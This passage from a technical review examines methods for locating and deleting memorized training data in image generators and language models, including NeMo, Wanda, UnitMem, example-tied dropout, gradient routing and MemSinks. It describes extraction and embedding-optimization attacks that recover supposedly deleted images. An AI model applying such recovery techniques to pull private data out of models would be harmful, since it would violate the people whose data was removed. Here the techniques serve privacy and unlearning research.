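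Attention also stood out in a different kind of model and data. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, calculate the part of each weight matrix that responds to the text to be removed, using only the inputs that the matrix receives:

$$W^{+}=W\,\Sigma^{+}\left(\Sigma^{+}+\Sigma^{-}\right)^{\dagger} .$$

Here $\Sigma^{+}$ and $\Sigma^{-}$ measure how strongly the target text and the text to be kept use each input direction, and $\dagger$ marks a generalized inverse. If a direction gets 90% of its use from the target text, the method assigns 90% of the matrix's response in that direction to the part it removes. In Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta, the largest shares were in the attention weights that decide which tokens to attend to and in the gate weights, which control how strongly each feed-forward neuron responds. Editing only these weights matched the overall result of editing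 every layer type, and leaving them out made the removal fail. However, Kwon and colleagues were erasing facts learned in fine-tuning, and text memorized during pretraining might be spread differently across the weights.

These results pose a problem for searches confined to feed-forward neurons. Chang and colleagues' methods could not have selected an attention head, and their deletions also skipped the lowest feed-forward layer. The later studies found some of the strongest signs of memorization in those two places.

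The feed-forward neurons they found may still be necessary. Merullo and colleagues suppressed recall by editing feed-forward weights alone, so in at least some models recall probably needs both kinds of component, and disabling either one stops it. A search limited to one kind can find neurons the model needs to recite an address, but it can't show that the address is stored in them or that removing them would do the least harm.

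## Checking whether the item is gone or only harder to trigger

Most of the experiments so far tested a deletion by giving the model a prompt that used to produce the memorized ending and checking whether it still did. If it doesn't, the model may have lost the text, or only the link between that prompt and the text. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with phone numbers, the same deletion could work much better for one prompt than for another.

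Before claiming that an item was stored only in the deleted neurons, researchers have to look for other ways to make the model produce it. They have done this most thoroughly with image generators, where they can search for new inputs automatically.

### How a caption steers an image generator

At each denoising step, a text-to-image diffusion model uses a network called a U-Net to predict the noise in the current picture. Before the first step, a separate text encoder converts the caption into a text embedding, which in Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a list of 59,136 numbers.

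The embedding $y$ enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, each of which multiplies it by two learned matrices:

$$K=yW_K,\qquad V=yW_V .$$

The keys $K$ determine how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word, and the values $V$ are the information that part receives. In most text-to-image models, the caption reaches the U-Net only through these keys and values. Switching off neurons in the value layers therefore blocks part of the caption's influence without changing the layers that generate the picture.

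The U-Net accepts any embedding of the right size, including one that no caption would produce. Someone who has downloaded the model can feed it such an embedding, but a visitor to a website that takes only captions can't.

### NeMo: a few neurons per caption

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons behind individual memorized captions in Stable Diffusion v1.4. When a caption is memorized, the model starts to remove noise in much the same way whatever the starting noise. Their method, NeMo, uses this to check quickly whether the model is still copying. It runs only the first step from several random starts and measures how similar the results are. The caption counts as memorized if the highest similarity between any two results is above 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary captions.

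The search covers the value layers in the first half and the middle of the U-Net:

1. Measure how unusual each neuron's activation is for the memorized caption, using $z=(a-\mu)/\sigma$. Here $a$ is the neuron's average absolute activation over the caption's tokens, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for ordinary captions.
2. Switch off every neuron with $|z|$ above 5. If the model is still copying, lower the cut-off by 0.25, add the most active neurons in each layer, and try again.
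3. Switch the flagged neurons back on, one layer at a time. If copying doesn't return, drop that layer's neurons from the list.
4. Do the same with each remaining neuron individually.

For captions that reproduce a training image almost pixel for pixel, the final list had a median of four neurons. Switching them off reduced the similarity between the generated and original images from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. For 28 of the captions, switching off a single neuron was enough. Image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed, even with 750 neurons switched off.

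Hintersdorf and colleagues write that such captions are memorized by a single neuron, but their search can't show that. Suppose copying an image requires two neurons, A and B, and the second step has flagged both. When the search switches A back on, copying doesn't return because B is still off, so A drops off the list. When it then switches B back on, copying returns, so B stays. The list now has one neuron even though the model used two. The count measures how few neurons need to be off to stop the copying, which may be far fewer than the model uses to copy.

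Some neurons were also shared across captions. Two in the first value layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that their neurons only trigger the copying, which other parts of the U-Net carry out.

### Wanda: the same weights for different images

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted*, searched the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion v1.5 instead. They adapted Wanda, a pruning method for language models that scores a weight by its size times the strength of its input:

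$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\;\lVert H_j\rVert_2 .$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to output $i$, and $H_j$ contains the activations of neuron $j$ for a set of memorized captions. For each output, the method selected the weights that scored in the top 1% and scored higher with the memorized captions than with an empty one. It repeated this over a few denoising steps and set all the selected weights to zero, which removed about 1% of the weights in the second half of each feed-forward layer.

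They ran the search on ten sets of ten memorized captions, and it selected largely the same weights for each set. They then made a pruned model from each set and tested it only on memorized captions outside that set. All ten models copied less than the original model. They concluded that memorized images share a compact part of the network.

Like the privacy neurons that served many phone numbers, weights shared by so many images can't show where a single photograph is stored.

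The scoring method also produces some of the overlap. The factor $|W_{ij}|$ is the same for every caption, so large weights tend to score highly whatever the caption. Comparing the scores with those for an empty caption doesn't correct for this, because many weights may score higher for any text than for none. The top-scoring weights for ordinary captions might overlap just as much, and measuring that would show how much of the overlap is specific to memorized captions.

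Chavhan and colleagues also tried to recover memorized images from a pruned model. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a set of photographs in which 100 appeared 50 times each. They then used an existing attack that generates many pictures per caption and looks for near-identical groups. It recovered 8 of the 100 repeated photographs before pruning and none afterward. However, the attack uses only captions, so it can't detect an image that the model would produce from some other input.

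### Searching for another trigger

Kowalczuk and colleagues looked for such inputs after pruning with NeMo or Wanda. Their test, which they call DoRI, leaves the pruned model's weights alone and adjusts the embedding until the model draws the removed image:

$$y^{(i+1)}=y^{(i)}-\eta\,\nabla_{y}\,\mathcal L\!\left(x_{\text{mem}},\epsilon,y^{(i)},t\right).$$

Here $x_{\text{mem}}$ is the memorized image and $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the noise $\epsilon$ added to the image at time step $t$. Each update uses fresh noise and a new time step, so the final embedding has to reproduce the image from any starting noise. The search begins from the original caption's embedding and stops after 50 steps.

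The table below gives the share of memorized images that the model still copied in at least one of ten attempts. The last two rows describe a different removal method, in which Kowalczuk and colleagues retrained the whole model.

| Removal method | Model | With the original caption | With an optimized embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0% | 72% |
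| NeMo | Stable Diffusion v2.0 | 6% | 100% |
| Wanda | Stable Diffusion v2.0 | 0% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning | Stable Diffusion v2.0 | 0% | 6% |

After NeMo, a single step brought back 73% of the images. Fewer came back after Wanda's pruning, 18% after ten steps and 49% after 25. The results for v2.0 cover only 32 images, and NeMo's usual settings didn't stop the copying there, so Kowalczuk and colleagues had to make it prune more.

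### Could the embedding contain the image?

One objection is that the search might be able to force the model to draw anything. Stable Diffusion's compressed form of an image has 16,384 numbers, while the embedding has 59,136, so the embedding itself could supply the picture. When Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 steps, it produced close copies of all 100 ordinary photographs they tried.

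Memorized images can be told apart from the rest by how quickly the search finds them. Most of the removed images reappeared within 50 steps, while at most 2% of non-memorized images appeared in that time. The figure for non-memorized images rose to 8% after 100 steps and 25% after 150, and copying them reliably took about 500. Even pictures that the model had generated from other captions took up to 200 steps.

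Kowalczuk and colleagues chose the 50-step limit because it separated the two groups, but the result doesn't depend on that exact limit. Within 150 steps, 91% of the images removed with Wanda could be reproduced, against 25% of the non-memorized ones. The gap also held when they kept the embedding vector shorter than that of any real caption. Non-memorized images then took 10,000 steps to reproduce, while memorized ones still came back within 50.

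The test could still overstate what remains in the weights. A pruned model that has kept half the details of a photograph might need only a little information from the embedding to complete it. The test would then count the image as fully retained, because it records only whether a copy appears, not how much of it came from the weights. It does show that the pruned models are much closer to producing these images than to producing images they never memorized.

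It also requires a copy of the target image, so nobody could use it to discover a picture they don't already have. Kowalczuk and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool. Their automated search for ordinary text prompts recovered no images after either kind of pruning, so pruning may be good enough for a service that accepts only captions. It is much weaker protection for a model that anyone can download, or for a person with a legal right to have their photograph erased.

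### Different triggers, different weights

Kowalczuk and colleagues then took one memorized image and ran the search from 100 random starting points. Every run ended with an embedding that reproduced the image, and the embeddings were at least as widely scattered as before. They reran the selection step of NeMo and Wanda with these embeddings in place of the caption. If the image depended on one set of weights, each embedding should have led to roughly the same selection.

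Agreement between two selections is the number of weights they share, divided by the number that appear in either. For Wanda, it was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 elsewhere. But NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, and these were counted as perfect agreement, so its high values mean little.

Kowalczuk and colleagues call this overlap limited, whereas Chavhan and colleagues had treated the overlap between sets of captions as evidence of a shared location. Both descriptions can be right. If two selections contain 100 weights each, an agreement of 0.6 means they share 75. With only 1% of the weights selected, chance would give about one, so Wanda selects many of the same weights each time. But the selections for different triggers of a single image overlapped no more than those for captions of different images, so the shared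 weights have little to do with any particular image.

Repeating the pruning didn't solve the problem. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo again on the new embeddings, pruned the neurons it found, and searched for further embeddings. By the fourth round, pruning blocked every embedding from the current round, but the next search still recovered 99% of the images.

Pruning more heavily did work, but it greatly reduced image quality. The table shows the effect of removing more weights with Wanda. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The intact model scores 14.4.

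| Weights removed | Images recovered by the search | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.9 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.2 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.4 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.5 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.3 |

The damage was greatest in pictures related to the removed images. With 10% of the weights removed, pictures generated from reworded versions of the memorized captions matched their captions less well, and they differed from the intact model's pictures by an FID of about 81. This damage may also explain why some of the memorized images are missing, because a model that draws everything badly will have trouble reproducing any image exactly.

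### Changing the whole model

The fine-tuning in the first table adjusts all of the U-Net's weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues first generated substitute images by running the memorized captions through a pruned model, which produced images of the same subject that were not copies. During fine-tuning, they kept searching for embeddings that triggered the original image and trained the model to generate the substitutes instead. They mixed in ordinary captioned images to maintain quality. After five passes through the data, the search recovered only 2% of the images, and FID had improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6.

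This result also helps to validate the test, because fine-tuning would have made no difference if 50 steps of optimization could recover any image the model had once seen. Other methods failed the test. The search recovered 39% of the images after a recent method for removing individual training images, and at least 97% after two methods designed to remove whole concepts, such as a style or a type of object.

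But the fine-tuned model had an advantage, because its training included the same kind of search that the test uses. Kowalczuk and colleagues report that it also resists other ways of optimizing the embedding. When they trained it further on images it had never memorized, to see whether the removed ones would return, the recovery rate rose only from 2% to 3%. This is a mild version of a relearning attack, in which someone trains an edited model on data related to the removed items and checks whether they come back. Unlike a search over embeddings, a relearning attack changes the weights, so it can be hard to tell whether an item survived the deletion or the new training put it back.

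The fine-tuned model may have overcorrected. After 50 steps of search, its pictures had an average similarity of 0.36 to the removed images, compared with 0.48 for images that the original model had never memorized. This comparison is rough because the two sets contain different pictures, but it suggests that the model learned to avoid the removed images rather than behave as if it had never memorized them. That would also count as an error by the standard Torkzadehmahani and colleagues used for image classifiers, which was to match a model retrained without the data. The avoidance could reveal which images were removed, since a model that avoids a photograph unusually strongly has probably had it removed.

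### How far "not local" follows

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization in these models is not local, and that removing an image requires changes to the whole model. Their results at least show that the images are not stored only in the neurons that NeMo finds, or only in the 1% of feed-forward weights that Wanda finds. If they were, they could not have come back so quickly from the pruned models.

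The broader conclusion is less secure. NeMo searches the layers where the caption enters the U-Net. If the image were stored in a small group of weights further along, deactivating neurons in those layers would leave that group unchanged, and an optimized embedding could still reach it through the remaining neurons. The model would then have many triggers for one stored copy. This fits Hintersdorf and colleagues' description of the neurons they found as triggers for copying that happens elsewhere.

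The evidence from activations has a similar gap. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that activations for different triggers of one image varied about as much as activations for different images. They measured this at the first denoising step, when the picture is still nearly pure noise. Different triggers could produce different activations at that step and still rely on the same weights later.

The success of fine-tuning doesn't settle the question either, because when training changes every weight, nobody can tell which changes mattered. Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA adapters), which failed to remove the images. But adapters limit the kind of change training can make, so their failure is weak evidence about where the images are. A better test would be to apply the same fine-tuning to one group of layers at a time.

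They acknowledge that they studied only some layers, and defend this by citing Hintersdorf and colleagues' finding that switching off neurons in the convolutional layers did not stop the copying. But if those layers held redundant copies, removing one set of neurons would have no effect. The images are probably spread fairly widely, since even after five rounds of NeMo there were other ways to trigger the copying, but nobody has yet tested the whole U-Net for a smaller store.

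### UnitMem: scoring a neuron by its favourite image

A different approach starts from the neurons and measures how selective each one is. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, introduced such a score, UnitMem, for image encoders trained without labels. These networks turn a picture into a vector and learn by giving similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. Maini and colleagues' method doesn't work here because it removes neurons until the label flips, and these encoders have no labels.

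UnitMem compares a neuron's response to its favourite training image with its average response to all the others:

$$\text{UnitMem}(u)=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}} .$$

A neuron that reaches 9 for one image and averages 1 for the rest scores 0.8, and a neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0. The response to each image is averaged over several randomly altered versions of it, so a chance reaction to one particular crop counts for less. To test the score against a known answer, as the INJ benchmark does, Wang and colleagues trained a single neuron on one image and checked whether UnitMem identified it.

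High-scoring neurons appeared throughout the encoders, including the first layers. Many responded strongly to individual images, whereas neurons in networks trained with labels tended to respond to a whole class. Unusual images produced higher scores than typical ones.

A high score shows that a neuron is selective, but not that it is necessary for recall. If the sample contains only one picture of a lighthouse, a neuron that detects lighthouses will seem to have memorized that picture. Showing that the neuron is necessary requires an intervention.

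Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, carried out such an intervention on a newer type of image generator. These models turn an image into a sequence of tokens and predict them in order, much as a language model predicts words. To extract a training image, an attacker supplies the first part of its sequence and lets the model generate the rest. The image counts as extracted if the result's similarity to the original is above 0.75.

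Kasliwal and colleagues scored the neurons in the first half of each feed-forward layer using 1% of the training images, then halved the weights of the highest-scoring ones. In RAR-XXL, which predicts one token at a time, the results were:

| Neurons changed | Extractable images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 1.48 |
| Top 1% | 68 | 3.21 |
| Top 5% | 26 | 5.12 |
| Top 10% | 13 | 7.3 |

Changing the top 1% more than doubled the FID but removed only seven of the 75 images. If these neurons mainly stored training images, one would expect the images to disappear before quality suffered. The results were better for VAR-d30, which draws a coarse picture first and then refines it. Halving the weights of its top 10% reduced the number of extractable images from 672 to 110 and raised FID only from 1.97 to 2.58.

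Setting the weights to zero did not help much, which is odd if the neurons hold the images, because removing them completely should erase at least as much as weakening them. Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to missing neurons because training regularly switched some off at random. They don't report the effect of halving the weights of the same number of random neurons, so some of the reduction may come from general damage. They also tested the edited models with the same attack as before, so the drop from 75 images to 13 doesn't show whether the other 62 are gone. Another starting sequence or an optimized input might still recover them.

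### Stress tests for text

Many ordinary prompts can make a language model recite a memorized passage. A prompt can start in the middle of the passage, change a word or place the passage in a new context. Most of the deletion tests in the earlier sections used only the passage's opening as the prompt, so an edit that blocked only recall from the opening would pass even if the model could still recite everything from the second sentence on.

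Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, use a stricter measure. They prompt the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from the passage, let it write the next 64 tokens each time, and record the longest exact match. They leave out prompts that already contain the start of the answer. A passage counts as gone only if none of these prompts makes the model reproduce a long piece of the rest.

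They also train a control model, which the image studies lack. They continue training a saved version of a Pythia model twice on the same data, except that one run also includes new passages repeated at a chosen rate. The passages come from web pages published after the original training data, so the control, trained in the other run, has never seen them and approximates the result of a perfect deletion. An edited model should do no better than the control when prompted with the passage, and no worse on other text.

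Earlier experiments gave reasons to doubt that a failed prompt shows the memorized text is gone. Huang and colleagues cite work in which blocking exact copies during generation did not stop the model from producing slightly altered ones, and other work that recovered memorized texts in contexts different from those in training. Their own experiments suggested that a model rebuilds parts of a memorized passage using its general language ability. They therefore developed stress tests for unlearning methods, and found that the methods often failed to remove the memorized text while also making the model worse at ordinary language.

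Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorization does not come from specific weights or mechanisms. As with the image generators, failed removals are only indirect evidence for this, because the tested methods missed some of what supports recall and a better method might find it. The planted passages also appeared late in training and at a controlled rate, so the results could differ for a text that appeared thousands of times during pretraining.

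Testing more prompts also makes a model more likely to produce part of the text without having memorized it. Huang and colleagues examined sequences that Pythia-6.9B seemed to have memorized although they were very rare in its training data. Of these, 54% followed a template whose variable parts were mostly in the prompt, 17% were counting or repeating sequences, and 8% combined common patterns according to a rule in the prompt. The remaining 21% were variants of other texts, differing in details such as spacing or punctuation, so a search for exact copies had undercounted them. In some cases, a version of the model saved before training reached the sequence could already produce it word for word.

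The same can happen after a deletion. An edited model given a company's name, its city and the first half of its postcode may complete the address from general information about the city. Giving the control model the same prompt would show how much of the answer is guesswork. The address counts as recovered only if the edited model gives details that the control cannot, such as the right house number.

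## Assigning examples to neurons during training

Finding where a network memorized an example is hard after training, partly because nobody chose the location. Some researchers therefore decide before training which neurons each example may use, train the network under that rule, and remove the assigned neurons at the end. This avoids the errors that come with ranking neurons or learning masks. But it works only for models trained this way, and it can't show where an ordinary network memorizes anything.

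### How example-tied dropout works

In 2023 Maini and colleagues followed their greedy search with a training method they call example-tied dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off a new random set of neurons at each training step. Example-tied dropout fixes the set for each example:

1. In every layer, choose a fraction $p_{\text{gen}}$ of the neurons to stay on for all examples. These are the generalization neurons.
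2. From the other neurons, give each training example its own small selection, with a size set by $p_{\text{mem}}$. These are that example's memorization neurons.
3. Whenever an example comes up in training, switch on the generalization neurons and that example's memorization neurons, and set the rest to zero.
4. After training, set all the memorization neurons to zero for every input.

In a layer of 100 neurons with $p_{\text{gen}}=0.3$ and $p_{\text{mem}}=0.2$, 30 neurons are always on. If $p_{\text{mem}}$ is a share of the whole layer, each example also gets 20 of the remaining 70. So 50 neurons are on for any one example during training, and 30 are left afterward.

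On their project page, Maini and colleagues describe memorization neurons as firing only for their own example. That is impossible when each example is assigned 20 of 70 neurons. At most three examples could have sets that don't overlap, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Each memorization neuron would be on for about 29% of them, or 14,300 images, and any two images would share about six neurons on average. An image can still have its own combination of neurons, since there are about $1.6\times10^{17}$ ways to choose 20 from 70.

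Memorization and generalization must separate because the two groups of neurons are on at different frequencies, since the training loss doesn't assign them different roles. Consider a cat photograph labelled "truck". Suppose that in each epoch, training on it adds 1 to the push towards "truck" from every neuron that is on, and that each of 5,000 other cat photographs subtracts 0.0002 from every neuron that is on for it. A generalization neuron is on for all of these photographs, so the changes cancel out. A memorization neuron of the mislabelled image is on for only about 1,430 of the other cats, so it loses 0.29 and keeps 0.71. Over many epochs, the wrong label builds up in the memorization neurons. Features that cats have in common build up fastest in the generalization neurons, because every cat photograph trains those neurons in the same direction.

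### Results on images

Maini and colleagues added example-tied dropout after each layer of a ResNet-9 and trained it on data with 10% of the labels wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after they removed the memorization neurons. For mislabelled images, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label.

| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Clean training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
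| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The 3.1% on CIFAR-10 is close to what a network that had never seen the wrong labels would score. After the removal, the network misclassifies 17.3% of test images. Each wrong label was chosen at random from nine classes, so such a mistake would match the wrong label one time in nine, or for 1.9% of images. The same calculation gives 0.08% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN. By this measure, almost all recall of the wrong labels depended on the memorization neurons.

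The removal also made the CIFAR-10 network misclassify about 4,100 of the 45,000 training images with their original labels. According to Maini and colleagues, most of these images were ambiguous, unusual, or mislabelled in the original dataset. Feldman's account of rare examples predicts such errors.

The generalization neurons probably memorized some clean images too. After the memorization neurons were removed, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 8 points higher for clean training images than for test images. The gap was 6 points for SVHN and had disappeared for MNIST. An unusual but correctly labelled photograph of a cat conflicts less with the other cat images than a mislabelled one does, so training is less likely to move it into the memorization neurons.

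The rise in test accuracy on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. Test images have no memorization neurons of their own, and Maini and colleagues don't say which neurons were on when they measured the 79.3%. If all of them were on, the network was in a state that never occurred during training, which could itself lower accuracy. Comparing the final network with an ordinary ResNet-9 trained on the same data would give a clearer answer.

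Maini and colleagues tried 12 combinations of $p_{\text{gen}}$ (0.1 to 0.6) and $p_{\text{mem}}$ (0.1 or 0.2) on CIFAR-10. After the removal, accuracy on mislabelled images stayed between 2.8% and 6.9%, so the method doesn't depend on one particular setting. At $p_{\text{mem}}=0.2$, raising $p_{\text{gen}}$ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised accuracy on clean training images from 86.9% to 95.0%, but also raised accuracy on mislabelled ones from 2.8% to 6.9%. This is because more generalization neurons can hold more of the rare images and more of the wrong labels.

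A network trained with ordinary dropout fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels, and a sparse network with 40% of the usual weights fitted 99.8%. The dropout result is not surprising, because that network was tested with all its neurons. The sparse network is a more useful comparison, since it shows that a much smaller network can still memorize nearly all the wrong labels. If the generalization neurons had the same capacity, they did not use it. However, keeping 40% of the channels in two neighbouring layers keeps only about 16% of the weights between them, so a sparse network with 16% of the weights would be a closer match.

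### Why it failed in small language models

Sakarvadia and colleagues tested example-tied dropout on their four-layer TinyMem models and found that it reduced memorization but severely hurt performance. On multiplicative number sequences with noise, memorization fell from 34.7% to zero, but accuracy on ordinary sequences fell from 97.0% to 41.6%. With backdoors, memorization fell from 99.5% to 0.2% and accuracy from 97.0% to 36.4%. The Wikipedia models never learned to predict text. Their perplexity stayed above 500 throughout training, compared with about 60 for models trained normally, and the paper's table lists it as infinite. These models also recited no memorized text, but a model that can't continue ordinary text can't recite memorized text either.

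The settings don't seem to explain the failure. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried $p_{\text{mem}}$ values of 1%, 5% and 10%. For the number sequences, their printed rule picks the run with the highest sum of accuracy and memorization, which is odd for a method meant to reduce memorization and may be a misprint. If they used this rule, none of the settings they tried on the noisy sequences reached an average accuracy above 41.6%.

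One possible cause is the small size of the transformer blocks. Judging by the parameter counts for models of different depths, the Wikipedia model's four blocks contain only about 0.8 million of its 7.2 million parameters, and nearly all the rest are token embeddings. Dividing such small blocks between shared and private neurons could leave too few of each. However, Sakarvadia and colleagues describe $p_{\text{mem}}$ as the share of neurons dropped after training. If that is correct, at least 90% of the neurons remained, which makes a shortage of neurons a less likely explanation.

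Another possible explanation is that the models learned mostly through the private neurons. Every training sequence, including the ordinary ones, gets its own neurons. Sakarvadia and colleagues trained some of their number-sequence models for as many as 3,500 epochs, compared with 50 for the image classifiers. With that much repetition, a model could fit each ordinary sequence with that sequence's own neurons, leaving little error for the shared neurons to reduce by learning the rule.

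The masks may also have been in the wrong place. A transformer carries information forward in a running vector for each token, and each block adds to it. Zeroing a component of this vector erases everything the earlier blocks added to that component, while zeroing a hidden neuron in a feed-forward layer removes only one term from what that layer adds. Sakarvadia and colleagues closely followed the code written for images but don't say which of these vectors they masked. The Wikipedia models had high perplexity from the start of training, which suggests that something prevented them from learning at all. Misplaced masks would explain this better than damage from the final removal.

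### Routing gradients

A different approach leaves every neuron on and controls which ones learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, replace a neuron's activation $h$ during training with

$$\tilde h=m\,h+(1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(h),$$

where $m$ is a mask value for the current example or token. The stop-gradient function $\mathrm{sg}$ returns its input unchanged but passes no gradient back. The two terms always add up to $h$, so the model's output is the same whatever the mask. If $m=1$, the gradient flows back through this neuron as usual, and if $m=0$, the weights that produce its activation don't learn from the example along this path.

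Cloud and colleagues' main experiments route words, topics and classes rather than single texts. In one, they trained a 303-million-parameter language model and routed its learning about the word "California" to a single component of the running vector. After training, the words most closely aligned with that component also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which the researchers had not routed. They call this absorption. They propose that once routed data have built a useful feature in one place, the model also uses it for related data, and so has less need to learn it elsewhere.

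Absorption helps with removing a topic because nobody has to label every relevant text. For a single memorized item, it could help or hurt. Unlabelled near-copies of a private address might end up in the same neurons as the labelled copy, which would be useful. But other people's addresses might end up there as well, and deleting the neurons would then damage those too.

Removing the routed neurons can also harm a model's performance on unrelated text. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on dangerous-biology text by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary text for 32 steps and, to test relearning, trained it on two biology texts. Afterward, the increases were 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for ordinary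 text, so the biology knowledge was harder to restore than general ability.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes Selective Gradient Masking, a variant that was better than the original at both removing the chosen knowledge and keeping the rest. Its targets were also broad, such as all biology in a model trained on Wikipedia, or one of the two languages in a bilingual model.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, applied gradient masking to particular texts. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and repeated 100 stories 128 times among 20,000 others that appeared once. In each feed-forward layer, the repeated stories could change only the memorization neurons, and the others only the generalization neurons.

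The resulting model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary one even before any neurons were removed. Repeated stories made up about 39% of its training stories, and the generalization neurons learned nothing from them. Removing the memorization neurons made the model even worse, and this extra damage grew as training went on.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the extra damage to co-adaptation. The memorization neurons still contribute to the output for ordinary stories, because blocking the gradient doesn't switch them off. Suppose a correct prediction needs a total contribution of 10, and the memorization neurons supply 3. The generalization neurons will then learn to supply the other 7. Deleting the memorization neurons reduces the total to 7 and makes the prediction worse, even though those neurons were never trained on ordinary stories.

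They prove a version of this for a simplified linear network. If $N$ training steps have passed since the network last saw the memorized example, the gap between the network after removal and one that never saw the example is at least proportional to

$$N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N,$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. Ghosal and colleagues describe the gap as growing with $N$. But this bound grows only until $N$ is about $1/\gamma$ and then shrinks towards zero, so the proof doesn't show that the damage keeps growing.

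The experiment may also somewhat understate how well gradient masking can work. Ghosal and colleagues chose the settings for gradient masking by the model's loss before removing neurons, but chose the settings for their own method by the loss afterward. They also don't mention the brief fine-tuning that Cloud and colleagues use to repair a model after removing neurons. Neither point explains why the masked model was already worse before removal.

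### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal and colleagues' method, MemSinks, is close to example-tied dropout. Each training text gets an ID number, which seeds a random choice of memorization neurons, called memorization sinks. The same neurons switch on whenever that text appears again. The main difference from gradient masking is that the shared neurons are on for every text and learn from all of them, including the repeated ones.

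Most sinks are off for any given text, which is meant to prevent the shared neurons from coming to depend on a particular sink (co-adaptation). Other texts also switch a given sink on less often, so they have fewer chances to overwrite what it has learned.

The first experiments used a model similar to GPT-2 Medium, with 344 million parameters, 24 layers and 4,096 feed-forward neurons per layer. About 2,870 neurons in each layer were shared and 1,230 were sinks. Each story switched on 30% of the sinks, or about 370.

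With all the sinks removed, the MemSinks model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. On the repeated stories, the ordinary model's loss was close to zero, while the MemSinks model's was about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. If the loss without memorization were 1.5 per token, for example, the MemSinks model's would be about 1.0, and it would typically give each correct token a probability of 37% instead of 22%. This is far from word-for-word recall, but the shared part of the model still retained something about these stories.

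Hard Concrete and integrated gradients did worse on an ordinary model trained on the same stories. For the same rise in loss on the repeated stories, they harmed the prediction of new ones more. When Ghosal and colleagues instead had the model memorize strings of random tokens attached to stories, integrated gradients removed the strings with little damage. Planted random strings may therefore be a poor substitute for natural text when testing a deletion method.

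The larger experiments used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a general text collection, but the training data also included 5,000 repeated TinyStories documents. An ordinary model had a much lower loss on these documents than on new stories. Training with MemSinks and then removing the sinks closed at least half of that gap. The resulting models also predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each document only once, so they kept the benefit of the repetition.

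To see how the sinks work, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with one story repeated every 40 steps. In an ordinary model, the loss on the story fell each time the story appeared and rose in between. With MemSinks, the swings became smaller later in training and the loss stayed lower. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* found that the lower layers of Pythia were the most involved in both memorization and forgetting, so sinks might matter most there. But Ghosal and colleagues used the same mask in every layer and don't report results by layer.

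Their mathematical account considers one feed-forward layer with its incoming weights frozen. A memorized text appears $k$ times in $N$ training steps, and each sink is on for a fraction $p$ of the other texts. The bounds on how strongly each group of neurons favours the memorized next token are

$$\text{shared}\le\gamma\left[k(1-c_{\min})-(N-k)\,\epsilon\,c_{\min}\right],$$

$$\text{sinks}\ge\gamma\left[k(1-c_{\max})-p\,(N-k)\,\epsilon\,c_{\max}\right].$$

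Here $\epsilon$ measures how similar the activations for the memorized text are to those for other texts, and $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ limit the probabilities the model can assign. In both lines, the first term is the amount the copies of the text add, and the second is the amount the other texts remove. The factor $p$ makes the second term smaller for the sinks. The paper defines $\epsilon$ as the smallest similarity to any other text, but the second bound requires the largest, so the result is better read as an illustration than as a proof.

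In the MemSinks experiments, switching on 30% of the sinks for each text worked best. At 70% the separation broke down, presumably because other texts overwrote the sinks too often. Smaller models lost more of their ability to predict new stories, which is consistent with size being part of the problem in TinyMem, whose Wikipedia model was nearly 50 times smaller than the one in the first MemSinks experiments. MemSinks also shows that assigning neurons to examples can work for text, at least when the masks cover only the hidden neurons of feed-forward layers.

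### What the method must know in advance

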